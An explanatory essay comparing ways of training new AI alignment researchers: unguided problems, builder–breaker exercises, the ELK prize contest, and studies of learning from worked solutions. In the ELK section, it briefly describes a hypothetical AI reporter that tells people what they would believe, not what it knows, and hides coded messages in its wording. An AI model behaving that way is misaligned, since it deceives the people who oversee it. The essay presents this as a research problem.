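# Training new alignment researchers: unguided problems, worked solutions, and what programs have measured

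## How alignment researchers are trained and what the disagreement is about

Technical AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, adds that the systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. Researchers train models, examine their inner workings and design tests for dangerous behaviour.

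Many new alignment researchers train in programs that last one to three months. Training courses teach a set curriculum, while research fellowships give each participant a project and a mentor. Program designers disagree about how much newcomers should struggle alone. Some would give them open problems early and let them find their own way. Others would have them study solved problems first. A third approach combines the two by having newcomers first make an attempt that the teacher expects to fail. The teacher then builds a lesson on what went wrong.

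### What participants do each day

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week training course in London. According to ARENA's report on its eighth run, which 26 people finished in June 2026, the course starts with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks cover the internals of language models, reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), with one week for each. Participants spend the last week on a project.

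A typical day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through coding exercises in pairs and can call a teaching assistant over Slack if they get stuck. In the evening everyone fills in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses the answers to match people with partners they work well with. The program becomes less structured over the weeks. ARENA promised in its call for applicants that participants could choose among further exercises after finishing the core of the interpretability week, and that in the final week they would pick a research paper and replicate its results, with teaching assistants still available.

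Participants also disagree about the right amount of teaching. Around ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for going too fast, while a similar number praised them. Some suggested longer lectures and less pair programming. Others wanted to read the material alone first and meet later for questions.

Part-time courses spread the same material over more weeks. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025 for people who could not leave a job or a degree. Its 21 participants met on Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00. Each Saturday they heard a one-hour lecture and then programmed in pairs, covering roughly one day of the ARENA course. They studied for about three and a half more hours between sessions and spent the last three of the 14 weeks on a project. The organisers left out reinforcement learning for lack of time.

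MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship of about three months. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of its alumni survey, reports a cohort size of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so many mentors have only one or two fellows. Fellows have no set exercises. Like junior researchers, they spend their days reading, writing code, running experiments, working out why experiments failed, and taking the results to their mentor. The two kinds of program overlap a little. In the winter of 2023–24, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda put his prospective MATS fellows through a month of remote coursework and a short research sprint before deciding whom to keep.

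### Procedures, concepts and research judgement

A trainee in either kind of program has three different things to learn.

*Procedures* are tasks one can do by following steps, such as training a model, implementing a published method or recording a network's internal activity. *Concepts* are the reasons a method works and the conditions under which it stops working. A trainee who knows the procedure but not the concept won't know what to do when the code runs without errors but the result is wrong. *Research judgement*, which MATS staff call "taste", is skill at choosing problems, designing tests and deciding when to abandon an approach.

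The evaluations week of the eighth ARENA course illustrates the difference between procedure, concepts and judgement. Participants followed a procedure to build working evaluations. Some then asked for more explicit guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and when a difference is statistically significant. Those last two questions are conceptual. Whether a given evaluation is worth building is a matter of judgement, which no set of exercises with model answers covers directly.

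The division matters because a teaching method that works well for one of the three may do little for another. Procedures are also by far the easiest to test. An examiner can find out in an hour whether someone can implement an algorithm, but may need months to learn whether they pick good problems. Whether the result of a teaching experiment applies to researchers therefore depends on what its final test measured.

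### One exercise with five amounts of help

The word "guidance" is vague without a specific task. A standard task in interpretability is to find the parts of a small language model that let it repeat a sequence.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most are transformers, built from layers that each contain several *attention heads*. At every token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies information forward from those with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies *induction heads*, a type of attention head that continues repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

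A model should continue the text "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex" with "Hart". This requires two attention heads in different layers. A head in the first layer records, at the position of "Hart", that the previous token was "Alex". A head in the second layer, working from the final "Alex", can then match that record and copy "Hart" as the next token. One layer is not enough, because without the record nothing links the final "Alex" to "Hart".

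An *unguided problem* is a task set without a method, hints or a solution. For example, a trainee might get a model and one question: which heads let it continue a repeated sequence, and how? The Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* come close to this, though they include a starter notebook. Solvers must work out the algorithm inside a small network trained on a toy task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. It is hard to keep a problem unguided, because learners can find help elsewhere. One learner who met the induction-head task in Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum reported, in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, that it took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's course material.

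When the question comes with tests, the trainee can check an answer. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, a study guide to the ARENA exercises, describes two suitable checks. One is to feed the model the same fifty random tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, an induction head should put its attention weight on the token 49 places back, the one that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which appears as a diagonal stripe in a plot of the weights. The other check is to switch the head off. The model's predictions on the second copy should get worse, and by more than when the trainee switches off an unrelated head. In this exercise the stripe test reveals much of the answer, since a trainee who knows where the stripe belongs can score every head and pick the highest. A designer who wants the search to stay hard would have to hide the criterion and return only "pass" or "fail".

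In a **question with hints**, a hint such as "Could one layer do this alone?" narrows the search without finishing it. Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, has a set of exercises in which readers write out an induction head's weights by hand. At the step where a head must select the previous position, the hint is to think about a two-dimensional rotation matrix. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, explains that he replicates a paper himself, and the places where he got stuck are likely to become hints.

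**Partly completed code.** The trainee gets a program with a gap in it:

```
def induction_score(weights, seq_len):
    # weights[i, j]: weight that token i gives to token j
    # average the weights along the induction stripe
    stripe = weights.diagonal(offset = ______)
    return stripe.mean()
```

The missing entry is `-(seq_len - 1)`, or −49 for a repeated sequence of fifty. To fill it in, the trainee must understand which token the head should select, but someone else has already decided to measure a stripe, use repeated tokens and take an average. McDougall made his first exercises on superposition (the way networks pack many features into few neurons) the same way, by deleting a few lines from each block of code in a published notebook.

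With a **full worked solution**, the trainee studies the entire solution, including the reasoning. The tutorial *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 lines*, from January 2023, is a real example for this exercise. It runs GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on the sentence about Alex Hart and on the same sentence with the surname Carroll. It then copies internal activity from the Carroll run into the Hart run, one place at a time, to see where the surname is stored. Copying the activity at the position of "Hart" after the seventh layer drops "Hart" to rank 1,920 among the model's predictions and raises "Carroll" to third.

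Repeating this everywhere shows that the behaviour is spread across many layers, so he switches to a two-layer model that can do the same task. He transplants the output of one head at a time and finds four that matter, one of them far more than the rest. Before examining what these heads do, he works out on paper how any two-layer model could solve the task and predicts each head's role. The attention weights match his prediction for three of the four, and he says he cannot tell what the fourth is doing. He also suspects that there is a second version of the circuit and names the experiment that would confirm it.

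That solution contains a procedure, a concept (the argument that one layer cannot suffice) and a piece of research judgement (dropping GPT-2 for a smaller model). Much of the disagreement between designers is about whether a reader picks up such judgement by watching someone else exercise it.

ARENA's material falls at different points on this scale depending on how students use it. McDougall tries to make each exercise test one idea, adds hints freely and annotates the solutions heavily so that students can follow them. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders Colab*, one of the ARENA exercise sets, comes as two notebooks, one with the exercises and one with the solutions. A pair of students who open the solutions after five minutes are studying a worked solution, but if they wait until lunch, they are doing something much closer to solving a problem unaided.

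### A failed attempt with and without a lesson

*Productive failure* is easy to confuse with an unguided problem because both start by giving the trainee an open question, which the trainee probably fails to solve. But in productive failure, teaching always follows and refers to the attempts. After the induction-head exercise, the teacher might collect what people tried, notice that several had searched for a single head that performs the whole task, and use that search to explain why the model needs a second head in an earlier layer.

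Productive failure therefore requires a problem whose answer someone already knows, whereas an unguided problem can be one that nobody has solved. A fellowship project fits neither definition. Its answer is unknown, so there is no accepted solution to show the fellow at the end, but it isn't unguided either, because a mentor can suggest a method or point out a dead end along the way.

### How experiments compare teaching methods

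Researchers on learning usually report the gap between two methods as an *effect size*, written *g*. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

$$g = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose learners who studied worked solutions average 65 marks on a test, a comparison group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *g* = 5/10 = 0.5. (The full formula pools the spread of both groups and shrinks the result slightly when the groups are small.) If the scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the worked-solutions group scores higher than about 69% of the comparison group. The groups still overlap so much that a random learner from the comparison group would outscore a random learner from the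 worked-solutions group about 36% of the time.

Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare tests with different marking scales, but a given gain also produces a larger *g* in a group of people with very similar abilities. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, the same five-mark gain would count as *g* = 1.0.

An effect size measures the gap between two groups, not its cause. If ARENA let participants choose between open questions and worked solutions, the more confident programmers might pick the open questions and score higher at the end for reasons unrelated to the method. *Random assignment* removes this problem by using a coin toss or a computer to pick each participant's method. The groups then differ only by chance in talent, prior knowledge, motivation and anything that nobody measured.

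Small groups can still give misleading results by chance. If a cohort of 26 is split into two groups of 13, an observed *g* of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.3, which includes both a modest harm and a very large benefit. Even a large cohort would not settle the question without random assignment. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course and selected participants using a coding test and interviews, so comparing its graduates with rejected applicants would measure the effects of selection as well as teaching.

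## The case for giving newcomers unguided problems

Supporters of unguided problems argue that trainees should practise working without a method because the job will require it. Physics students can spend years on exercises with known answers because physicists agree on which methods work, but alignment researchers have no such agreement. They also dispute which problems matter most, and nobody can fully test a method for controlling a very advanced AI before that AI exists.

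Advocates of unguided problems also worry that newcomers who read the standard way of dividing up a problem may struggle to think of another. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on what he considers the core of alignment, advises newcomers to study what earlier researchers learned but to defer to them as little as possible. He worries most about background assumptions, because people can build years of research on one before questioning it. He tells mentors to give firm but abstract advice, like a climbing coach who says "try more varied methods" instead of "put your foot here". He acknowledges that he offers no evidence for any of this, and he doesn't know how well his own mentoring worked.

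A person can accept one of these arguments without the other. If newcomers who have read nothing all think of the same few ideas, keeping them away from the literature won't produce variety. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who trained about a dozen people in 2022, believes that most newcomers start with the same ideas, but he still wants them to practise without a method.

### Wentworth's 2022 training stream

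In *MATS Models*, John Wentworth (2022) describes the training he ran as one stream of the summer 2022 MATS fellowship. The three-month program began with three weeks of exercises. Participants worked in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the theorist put ideas into words and writes up the team's work. When drawing out an idea, the distillitator asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but does not suggest solutions or point out flaws. Wentworth's reason is that a listener can easily replace a vague new idea with a different one. He limited teams to three because in larger groups somebody usually ends up watching.

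In one exercise, a participant reads the abstract of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field. After each sentence, the participant sketches a concrete example of what it might mean, while a partner complains that the example is too vague. Another exercise is to find three stable equilibria unlike anything the participant has thought of as an equilibrium before.

Few of the exercises have answers that participants can check for themselves. An exception is estimating how long each part of a program will take to run, which they can check by running it. When teams practised designing quick experiments, they relied heavily on Wentworth to tell them whether their designs were good.

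Wentworth gave "pretty minimal object-level feedback", meaning feedback on the content of people's ideas, because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. But his trainees still had detailed instructions for how to search, which is much more guidance than an unguided problem provides, so the stream is weak evidence for leaving newcomers alone. Wentworth doesn't know whether the workshops teach lasting skills, though he reports that people found it valuable to do each of them once.

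### Building and breaking proposals

About fifteen people in the program also wrote out what Wentworth calls the game tree of alignment. They listed strategies for making AI safe, then how each strategy fails, how one might patch it, how the patch fails, and so on. The purpose was to notice which obstacles turn up on many branches, since those are probably the ones worth working on, and nobody expected a strategy to survive. The tree was a huge nested list in a shared document, and many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

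Wentworth notes the resemblance to a method used by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In it, a "builder" proposes a solution and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it fails. Suppose the builder proposes an AI that only answers questions and never acts. The breaker replies that this won't help if, six months later, a rival company releases an AI that does act. The builder might then suggest asking the first AI how to persuade the rival to stop, and the breaker examines that plan too.

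Benson-Tilsen thinks newcomers should do five or ten times as much of this as they otherwise would. He tells them to start with complete proposals, because someone who works on a single component can push the difficulty into another part of the system without noticing.

In most sciences, a bad idea eventually fails an experiment. This exercise relies on a colleague's counterexample instead, and it has no built-in way to check whether the counterexample is right.

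People can also practise alone. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, compiled a few dozen exercises for people who have finished an introductory alignment course, and rated their difficulty from one to three stars. Some test standard knowledge of machine learning, while others are open research questions. Ngo hadn't tried to solve them all, so he warned that the ratings might be well off. One exercise is to explain why *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI learns a person's goals by working with them, does not solve alignment. One reader followed the link to the suggested answer, couldn't see how it was relevant, and wrote a different one. A learner working alone would have had trouble telling which answer was better.

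The game tree fits poorly with the argument that exposure narrows people's thinking, because Wentworth wants his trainees to converge. He points out that he, Christiano and the researcher Scott Garrabrant all ended up working on essentially the same subproblem, how to match the concepts inside an AI to the concepts people use. He says that Christiano reached it within months of adopting the builder–breaker method, after years on other approaches. Wentworth hopes the game tree will get newcomers to such subproblems sooner. But convergence among three researchers from one small community is weak evidence that this subproblem is the right one to work on.

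### Practice on hard problems

Wentworth thinks three weeks was not enough to produce researchers with skills like his own, and he would want about a year. Part of the extra time would go to what he calls "Practice on Hard Problems", in which the trainee picks a problem that everyone else has failed to solve and aims to solve it outright, not just make progress on it.

Wentworth had spent at least a month on each of these:

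- finding an efficient way to solve 3SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of three-part conditions
- multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in roughly *n*² steps (the school method takes about *n*³)
- splitting a large whole number into its factors in a time that grows only as a polynomial in its number of digits
- the Collatz conjecture
- beating the financial markets.

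The Collatz conjecture is the easiest to state. You start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1, as in 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

Wentworth expects the trainee to fail, but hopes they gain habits such as guessing the rough result before starting a giant calculation and looking early for signs of whether an approach is on track. He also thinks the trainee will make no progress on such a problem with standard tools, and so will have to look for a deeper insight.

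Trainers now need to check that a problem is still open before they set it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The Collatz conjecture is still open according to ProofAtlas, a site that collects computer-checked mathematics, although a recent partial result shows that a fixed share of starting numbers reach 1 quickly.

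The 2022 stream did not include this kind of practice, but Wentworth had tried it the year before with one apprentice. *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021) sets out a plan for Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research, to spend several months on hard problems, mostly outside alignment. Wentworth chose no outcome to measure, because he expected success to be obvious.

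In September 2022 Wentworth wrote in the comments that the practice had never properly got going. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom to choose problems, and now thought he should have assigned them at first and worked on problem choice later. He also thought he should have taught the habit of inventing concrete examples before the technical material. At the end of 2022 he still favoured hard problems, but wanted a small team to work on them, because he had become convinced that about three people working full-time in one room focus much better than people in other arrangements.

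His own career only partly supports the method. He spent about five years on related problems before turning to alignment, and he estimates that this later saved him three or four years. He says the faster progress alone would not have justified those five years, though he also got other things out of them.

### How much time the program saved

The best-known numbers for this approach come from Wentworth's *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. People with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as he once did. His impression is that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to work that is plausibly useful. He thinks his program shortened this by about three years for the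 median participant.

Wentworth labels the whole post "highly subjective and tentative" and says the five-year figure rests on very limited data. The three-year figure means that, at the end of the summer, participants' project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He designed the training, taught it and judged the results, with no comparison group. He rated the project ideas before anyone could know how the projects would turn out.

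A commenter asked what a planned shared house for new AI safety researchers in Berlin could learn from the post. Wentworth's main advice was to track how often people change projects, as a sign of progress, though he warned that this measure would stop working if people aimed for it. Most of his participants changed direction several times, but he had encouraged them to, so the changes are weak evidence that their judgement had improved.

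He also credits the sessions with the most expert contact. For two days, participants practised predicting what Wentworth would say about an idea, and he gave them intensive feedback. On a third day they did the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Wentworth calls these sessions costly and doesn't think most groups should copy them. If they produced much of the benefit, a version that replaced the experts with peer discussion would save less time.

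### Objections to Wentworth's account

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that the supposedly bad ideas were neither crazy nor bad. Training an AI to interpret another AI, for example, is an entire research topic. A newcomer who suggests it may have found a reasonable thing to work on, though not a solution to alignment. If Hubinger is right, part of Wentworth's five years is the time people take to adopt Wentworth's view of the field.

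Later results favour Hubinger, at least for problems that researchers can define clearly. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an early trial in which a method devised by AI systems produced no statistically significant improvement when the company applied it to its production models. But in August 2026 Anthropic reported much better results on ten known alignment failures. The best methods that AI systems found beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the systems off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. These results make "train an AI to help" an odd example of an idea that newcomers need years to get over, though they don't show that AI can do the work Wentworth cares about most, where nobody can yet say what a correct answer looks like.

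The statistician Radford Neal raised a different problem. He pictured a newcomer proposing one idea after another while a mentor explains why each fails. The breakthrough might come from noticing that one explanation is wrong, but a newcomer used to accepting them is unlikely to notice. Neal thought it would be easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation.

Wentworth answered that he doesn't train people that way. He thinks the exercises work best in a group of peers who argue freely, with only occasional feedback from someone more experienced. The aim is for people to find the flaws in their own plans. This addresses deference to a mentor, but peers can also agree on a bad counterexample, and newcomers have less knowledge that could help them spot the mistake.

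Jan Kulveit, another researcher, suspected that too many people already think in a crude imitation of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that he had told participants to keep their model of him separate from their own views. Several times, when he disagreed with one participant, the participant answered that they had predicted his objection using their "John model". Wentworth admits that this is only indirect evidence. A person can disagree with a mentor's conclusions and still have absorbed the mentor's way of framing the question.

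The hardest objection to answer came from Quintin Pope, who doubted that people can reliably rule out ideas without experiments. He said nobody had given him a clear, mechanistic reason why rewarding an AI for making a person smile is bound to fail, rather than a terrible idea that will probably fail. Wentworth replied that nobody can prove such things either way in a field this young. He argued that if an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should drop it and leave one or two others to look closer.

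That seems a sensible way to allocate researchers, but its value as training depends on whether the dismissals are usually right. Trainees who practise on bad counterexamples will learn to be confident about the wrong things.

### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest

In early 2022 ARC offered the public money for solutions to its main research problem. The contest shows what many people did with an unsolved problem, though ARC did not design it as an experiment on training.

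The problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge* or ELK, is how to get an AI to say truthfully what it knows. In one example, a camera guards a diamond and an AI predicts what the camera will show. The AI may register internally that a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen with a fake picture in front of the lens. ARC wants to train a "reporter" that answers questions from what the AI knows. But training could instead produce a reporter that says whatever a person watching the video would believe. In ordinary cases the two reporters give the same answers, so rewarding answers that look right to people cannot separate them.

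In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any proposed way of training the reporter that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal ARC had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants had this test to aim at, and ARC provided written guidance and offered brief feedback on outlines, but no one knew the answer. A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

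The judging worked like a long round of builder and breaker. Some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are useful. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words. Other entrants had already blocked this by removing the original phrasing and checking that the answers were consistent. ARC's counterexample to those proposals was a reporter that hides its code in details people can't observe, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Proposals that failed against the first counterexample got an honourable mention, while those that required the second, harder one won prizes.

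Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of those people shared $70,000. Over the whole contest, the center received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The contest awarded about one prize for every six proposals, which is a good result for a contest that posed an unsolved problem and lasted only weeks. The quality surprised the organisers, and several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But entrants were self-selected, and some may already have been capable researchers, so the prizes don't measure how much anyone learned by taking part.

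ARC was also surprised by how similar the proposals were. Most explored approaches that its own staff had already considered. Wentworth would expect this, since he thinks newcomers start from the same few ideas. Exposure to ARC's report could also explain the similarity, since the entrants had all read about its diamond, its reporter and its list of failed strategies. Or the problem may have few natural approaches. To separate these explanations, ARC would have needed a second group that worked on the problem without reading the report.

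### Refine and AFFINE

Refine was a more direct attempt to produce original thinkers. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran this paid three-month program in 2022 for people who wanted to develop their own research directions. Adam Shimi, who led the program, hoped to create researchers whose agendas differed radically from the established ones. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he reports that none of the five participants in the first cohort met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing a direction, a fourth had moved to building up the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before doing alignment research.

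The program did better by other measures. Participants published around 25 posts, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. However, some participants already worked in the field, and other researchers gave negative feedback. In the exit survey, all five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

Five people are too few to show that the approach fails. Even if a program turned one in five participants into researchers with radically new agendas, which would be a remarkable success, about a third of five-person cohorts would include no such researcher.

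Shimi's diagnosis is more informative than the score. He partly blames recruitment, because he had advertised on websites and chat groups whose members were much alike. He also thinks the program lacked structure, since it consisted mostly of discussing his own ideas about how to do research and giving feedback on participants' ideas. He now considers three things necessary at the start: explicit exercises, early practice in finding flaws in people's models of alignment, and a broad survey of existing work. He recommends the survey even though his whole aim was originality, which, according to the argument about exposure, such a survey would harm. Conjecture had no plans for a second cohort.

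AFFINE, a month-long residential seminar, tried a similar approach in 2026 with thirty participants. Its organisers argue that AI systems are getting good at well-specified problems, so people should learn to find the right questions. There were talks and mentors, but participants learned mostly from one another, using an app where they could list topics they were willing to explain. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge their output, but according to *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), the participants did not believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them outright that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant headway on in a month.

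Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. The organisers most wanted people to think freely, which they say they cannot measure. This kind of rating also can't measure whether anyone's ideas improved.

For the next seminar, they want fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboard. They also plan to open with a clearer statement of purpose and a curriculum on the hard problems and the obvious gaps in current models. Like Wentworth and Shimi, they finished a loosely structured program wanting to give newcomers more direction at the start.

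## The case for studying worked solutions first

Some educational psychologists would give newcomers far more direction than Wentworth, Shimi or the AFFINE organisers now want to. They think novices should start by studying complete solutions, because a novice can solve a problem correctly and still learn very little from it.

### How searching for an answer gets in the way of learning

Suppose a student who is new to algebra has to isolate *a* in this equation:

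$$\frac{a+b}{c} = d$$

The student has no stored method, so they work backwards from the goal of getting *a* alone on one side, which means they have to remove *b* and *c*. They first try subtracting *b*, but *b* is inside the fraction, so the equation only gets longer. They go back and multiply by *c* instead, which gives *a* + *b* = *cd*. Then they compare this with the goal again and subtract *b*.

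While searching, the student has to keep track of the goal, the current equation, the difference between them and the moves that have already failed. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Kirschner, Sweller and Clark cite estimates that working memory holds only about four to seven new items, and suspect that people can actively work with just two or three. *Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on working memory. The search uses up most of that capacity, so the student may reach *a* = *cd* − *b* without noticing the pattern that would solve the next problem, which is to clear the denominator first when a sum sits above it.

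John Sweller, who developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s, calls a stored pattern of this kind a *schema*. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Sweller's 1988 paper, a schema lets people recognise a type of problem and the moves it normally requires. Chess offers some evidence that expertise consists largely of such patterns. Experts who glance at a position from a real game can reproduce it far better than novices, but they have no advantage when the pieces are placed at random, which suggests that they have more stored patterns rather than a larger working memory.

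A worked solution to the algebra problem has three lines:

$$\frac{a+b}{c} = d \;\;\rightarrow\;\; a+b = cd \;\;\rightarrow\;\; a = cd-b$$

With nothing to search for, the student can spend their attention on why the denominator goes first.

A trainee looking for induction heads has more to keep track of than the algebra student: the shape of each array, the library's names for the model's internal activity, and the definition of an induction head. They could spend an hour fixing a bug in the array shapes and produce the right plot without understanding any better why the circuit needs two layers.

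### Experiments on algebra and software

Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and were better at telling apart equations that looked similar but needed different methods, which fits the idea of stored patterns.

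The other four experiments compared studying worked solutions with solving conventional problems. Students who studied solutions finished considerably faster, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, according to Matuschak, both groups studied for the same time, but the students who had studied solutions took about half as long on similar test problems and made about a fifth as many errors.

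But the advantage was limited to problems with exactly the same structure. A student who had studied the equation above would be quick to solve (*x* + *y*)/*z* = *w*, but might do no better than other students on *c*/(*a* + *b*) = *d*. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices pick up a few specific patterns, and may learn general rules only after a lot of practice with a wider range of patterns.

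This is a serious limitation for research training, since researchers rarely meet the same problem twice. Teachers can reduce it by choosing the examples carefully. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes a geometry experiment by Paas and van Merriënboer in which students either studied solutions to six problems or solved the problems themselves. Some students got six problems of one type, and others got a mixture of two types. The test required students to combine familiar steps in new ways. Those who had studied solutions did better on it, and they also gained more from the mixture than those who had solved the problems.

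Quilici and Mayer found something similar with statistics students choosing which test suited a problem. Novices tend to sort problems by topic. When the same set of stories illustrated every type of test, students could no longer rely on the topic, and they chose the right test more often. A course on interpretability could do the same by showing two methods on one dataset, and then each method on several datasets.

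The advantage of studying worked solutions first may not last. In *An Analysis of the Worked-Example Effect Using Animated Demonstrations*, Lewis and Barron taught 122 undergraduates to use a graphics program. The students all saw the same introduction and were then randomly assigned to four groups. Those who watched a ten-minute demonstration before practising put a picture together faster than those who only practised. A week later, when everyone assembled a different picture, the groups performed about equally.

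### The average effect in mathematics

The *worked-example effect* is the finding that novices who study worked solutions learn more than novices who only solve the same problems. The largest summary of the evidence in mathematics is *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023), which combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of learners ranging from primary-school children to university students. The average effect was *g* = 0.48 in favour of worked solutions.

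Results vary widely around that average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, covered 49 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43. Individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of the 185 were negative. The team estimated that about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. So worked solutions usually help, but a course designer can't assume that a particular set will produce a gain of half a standard deviation.

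Barbieri and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences in effect. Worked solutions had a medium effect both for students first learning a skill and for those practising it. Correct solutions had larger effects than incorrect ones or a mixture of the two. This is a reason to include some solutions that work in alignment training, where much of the reading consists of failed proposals and the reasons they fail. The result supports no more than that, because a school exercise with a planted mistake is very different from a research proposal that a colleague has refuted.

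The most surprising result was that worked solutions had a smaller effect when they came with prompts asking students to explain the steps. Many psychologists had recommended these prompts as a remedy for passive reading.

### The 2006 dispute over minimal guidance

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark used the worked-example effect in a much broader argument against minimally guided teaching, which they said included discovery learning, inquiry learning and problem-based learning. They argued that half a century of experiments had shown such teaching to be less effective for novices.

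Kirschner and colleagues distinguish the way experts work from the way people become experts. A scientist investigating something new already has a large store of knowledge to guide the search, and a student doesn't. Their argument is a direct objection to the idea that trainees should practise without a method because researchers work without one.

In an experiment by Klahr and Nigam, some students were taught science through direct instruction with examples, while others had to discover it themselves. Far more students learned the material from direct instruction. The few who discovered it themselves were no better at applying it in new situations than those who were taught it, so they had not gained a deeper understanding from the struggle.

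Students may not notice that they are learning less. According to a 1982 review by Clark, less able learners who chose a less guided version of a course tended to enjoy it, even though they learned less from it. That is a reason to be careful with participants' ratings of loosely structured programs.

A commentator in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, applied all this to programming courses and admitted finding it unintuitive. It still seemed obvious to the commentator that people learn to program by programming.

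Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, agreed that there is little evidence for unguided discovery, but objected that problem-based and inquiry learning are guided. In a problem-based medical course, for example, a group of students works on a patient's case while a tutor keeps asking them to explain their reasoning. The students fill in a whiteboard with columns for facts, hypotheses, what they need to learn and what to do next. Some science software requires pupils to plan a model before building it. These courses also use demonstrations by experts, which are hard to distinguish from the worked solutions that Kirschner and colleagues recommend.

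The two sides also read the evidence from medical education differently. Kirschner and colleagues cite a review in which students on problem-based courses scored lower on basic science exams and ordered more unnecessary tests for patients. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues point to a later meta-analysis that found no effect on factual knowledge but a moderate benefit when students had to apply what they knew. They also describe an experiment in which Capon and Kuhn randomly assigned business students to learn a concept with either the problem or the lecture first. The students did equally well on factual questions either way, but they wrote better-integrated explanations of the concepts they had learned through problems.

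The largest study in the reply compared 1,803 pupils in an American city who took inquiry-based science units with 17,562 pupils at other schools. The inquiry pupils did better on the state exam, with effect sizes of 0.44 in one cohort and 0.37 in the next, but the schools may have differed in other ways. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues acknowledge that controlled experiments on inquiry learning are scarce and say that nobody yet knows how to balance inquiry with direct teaching.

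Much of the dispute is therefore about which courses count as unguided. Both sides would object to giving a newcomer an open problem without help. A day at ARENA, with its lecture, hints and teaching assistants, is much closer to what Hmelo-Silver and colleagues defend, so the evidence against discovery learning is little help in deciding whether ARENA's trainees should see solutions earlier.

### Passive reading and how to prevent it

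A worked solution helps only if the learner thinks about it. In a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues, students who knew no physics studied solved problems. The more successful ones kept stopping at steps the text didn't justify and working out the justification themselves. Psychologists call this *self-explanation*. Renkl later found that only a minority of students study this way. Some successful students predicted the next step and then checked it, while others worked out which principle each step relied on. Most students spent little time on the solutions and read them superficially.

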